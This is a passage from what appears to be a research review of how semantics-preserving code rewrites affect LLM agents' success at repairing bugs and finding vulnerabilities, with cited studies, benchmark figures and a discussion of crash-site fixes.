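In the best-controlled test of repair agents, rewriting the code had a small effect. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Jagged Frontier*, took 54 ordinary bugs from two versions of SWE-bench and rewrote parts of the repositories, for example by renaming local variables, swapping the branches of conditions and adding code that never runs. Each agent attempted each bug 20 times in the original repository and once in each of 20 rewritten ones, to separate the effect of rewriting from normal variation between runs.

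In tests of 16 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark, rewriting parts of the code lowered the average success rate by at most 6.7 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant in six combinations. This is good evidence against the idea that repair agents merely match surface patterns. But the rewrites targeted only about 7% of the lines in a typical task, and the tasks involved general bugs rather than vulnerabilities specifically. The agent also had a description of the problem.

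Other repair studies report larger effects. *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (De Koning, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on fixing single Java functions. On an older set of bugs, average success fell by 4.1% for GPT-4o and 15.98% for Llama 3.1 after the functions were rewritten.

The negative log-likelihood, −log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}), measured how familiar the original code was to each model. It is low when the model can easily predict each piece of text from what came before. The falls in success were strongly related to this measure and were smaller on newer bugs. Some of the lost success therefore probably came from recalling known fixes, and the rest may be better evidence about understanding.

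In *DynaFix* (2025), two repair systems failed on rewritten versions of 37.22% and 54.43% of the bugs they had previously fixed. These rates probably exaggerate the effect because they leave out bugs that the systems fixed only after the rewrite, and a model that fixes a bug once may fail on a second attempt even if nothing has changed. *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) tested security repairs directly. Renaming local variables made older, specially trained models fail on 40% to 70% of the cases they had solved, but there were only ten cases.

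*PatchBench* rewrites the code around every flaw but doesn't report solve rates for the same tasks with the original code, so its results can't isolate the effect of the rewriting.

Explanations appear more fragile than repairs. Lu and colleagues rewrote 100 small artificial programs and scored whether models identified the true cause of each flaw. The average F1 for reasoning fell by about half, from 53.5% to 26.8%. The paper reports this 26.7-point difference as a 26.7% drop. When the prompt named the type of weakness, the score fell less, from 62.0% to 47.5%.

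Success at finding flaws may also depend on how the code is written. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary refactoring cut GPT-5.6 Sol's average success at finding a known flaw from 63.3% to 36.8% on a small set of selected tasks. Repair agents may be less affected because they start with a description or crash report and can run the program to check their ideas.

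A more radical test changes the code's meaning but not its appearance. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict the results of programs under altered rules, such as a plus sign meaning subtraction. Accuracy reached 90% under the normal rules but fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points under the altered rules and in more complex programs.

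People would also find such programs confusing, and maintainers rarely see them. The result still matters for security because flaws often occur where familiar code does something unexpected. In mruby, the faulty check looked normal because the wrong number it used, 14, was the correct limit in the ordinary case.

### Objections to these tests

All of this evidence concerns behaviour, and no benchmark can measure understanding directly, whether in a model or a human programmer. Separating understanding from performance is still useful because no test covers every input, and an agent that has found the cause of a vulnerability is more likely to write a patch that also works on untested inputs. A fair objection to this separation is that if a patch handles every input correctly, users gain nothing from knowing what its author understood.

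A guard at the crash site can also be the right fix. In the caption library, a length check in `read_caption` protects against every caller, including any added later. *Localizing Patch Points From One Exploit* (2020) found that developers patched away from the crash location in about 44% of the CVEs it studied, and at it in the rest. *Locating Crashing Faults based on Crash Stack Traces* (2014) cites earlier work in which around 60% of bug reports were fixed at a location on the crash stack. The figure for SEC-bench is 69%. These studies use different programs and definitions, but all suggest the crash is a sensible place to start.

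*PatchBench* leaves out flaws that developers fixed on the crash stack, which are the most common kind, so its solve rates shouldn't be used to estimate a model's success on memory errors in general. As a rough calculation, if GPT-5.6 Sol correctly fixed all 208 SEC-bench flaws of this kind and 59.2% of the other 92, it would score about 87%. That is well above its result on *PatchBench*, but ten points below the 97.3% it achieved when patches were judged only by the PoC.

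The assumption about the 208 is generous, since a patch in the right function can still be wrong. But the 92 may be easier than the tasks in *PatchBench*, which also had to meet the limit on ρ and contain rewritten code. Running the stricter checks on an unselected set of flaws, and reporting fixes on and off the crash stack separately, would give a measurement instead of this estimate.
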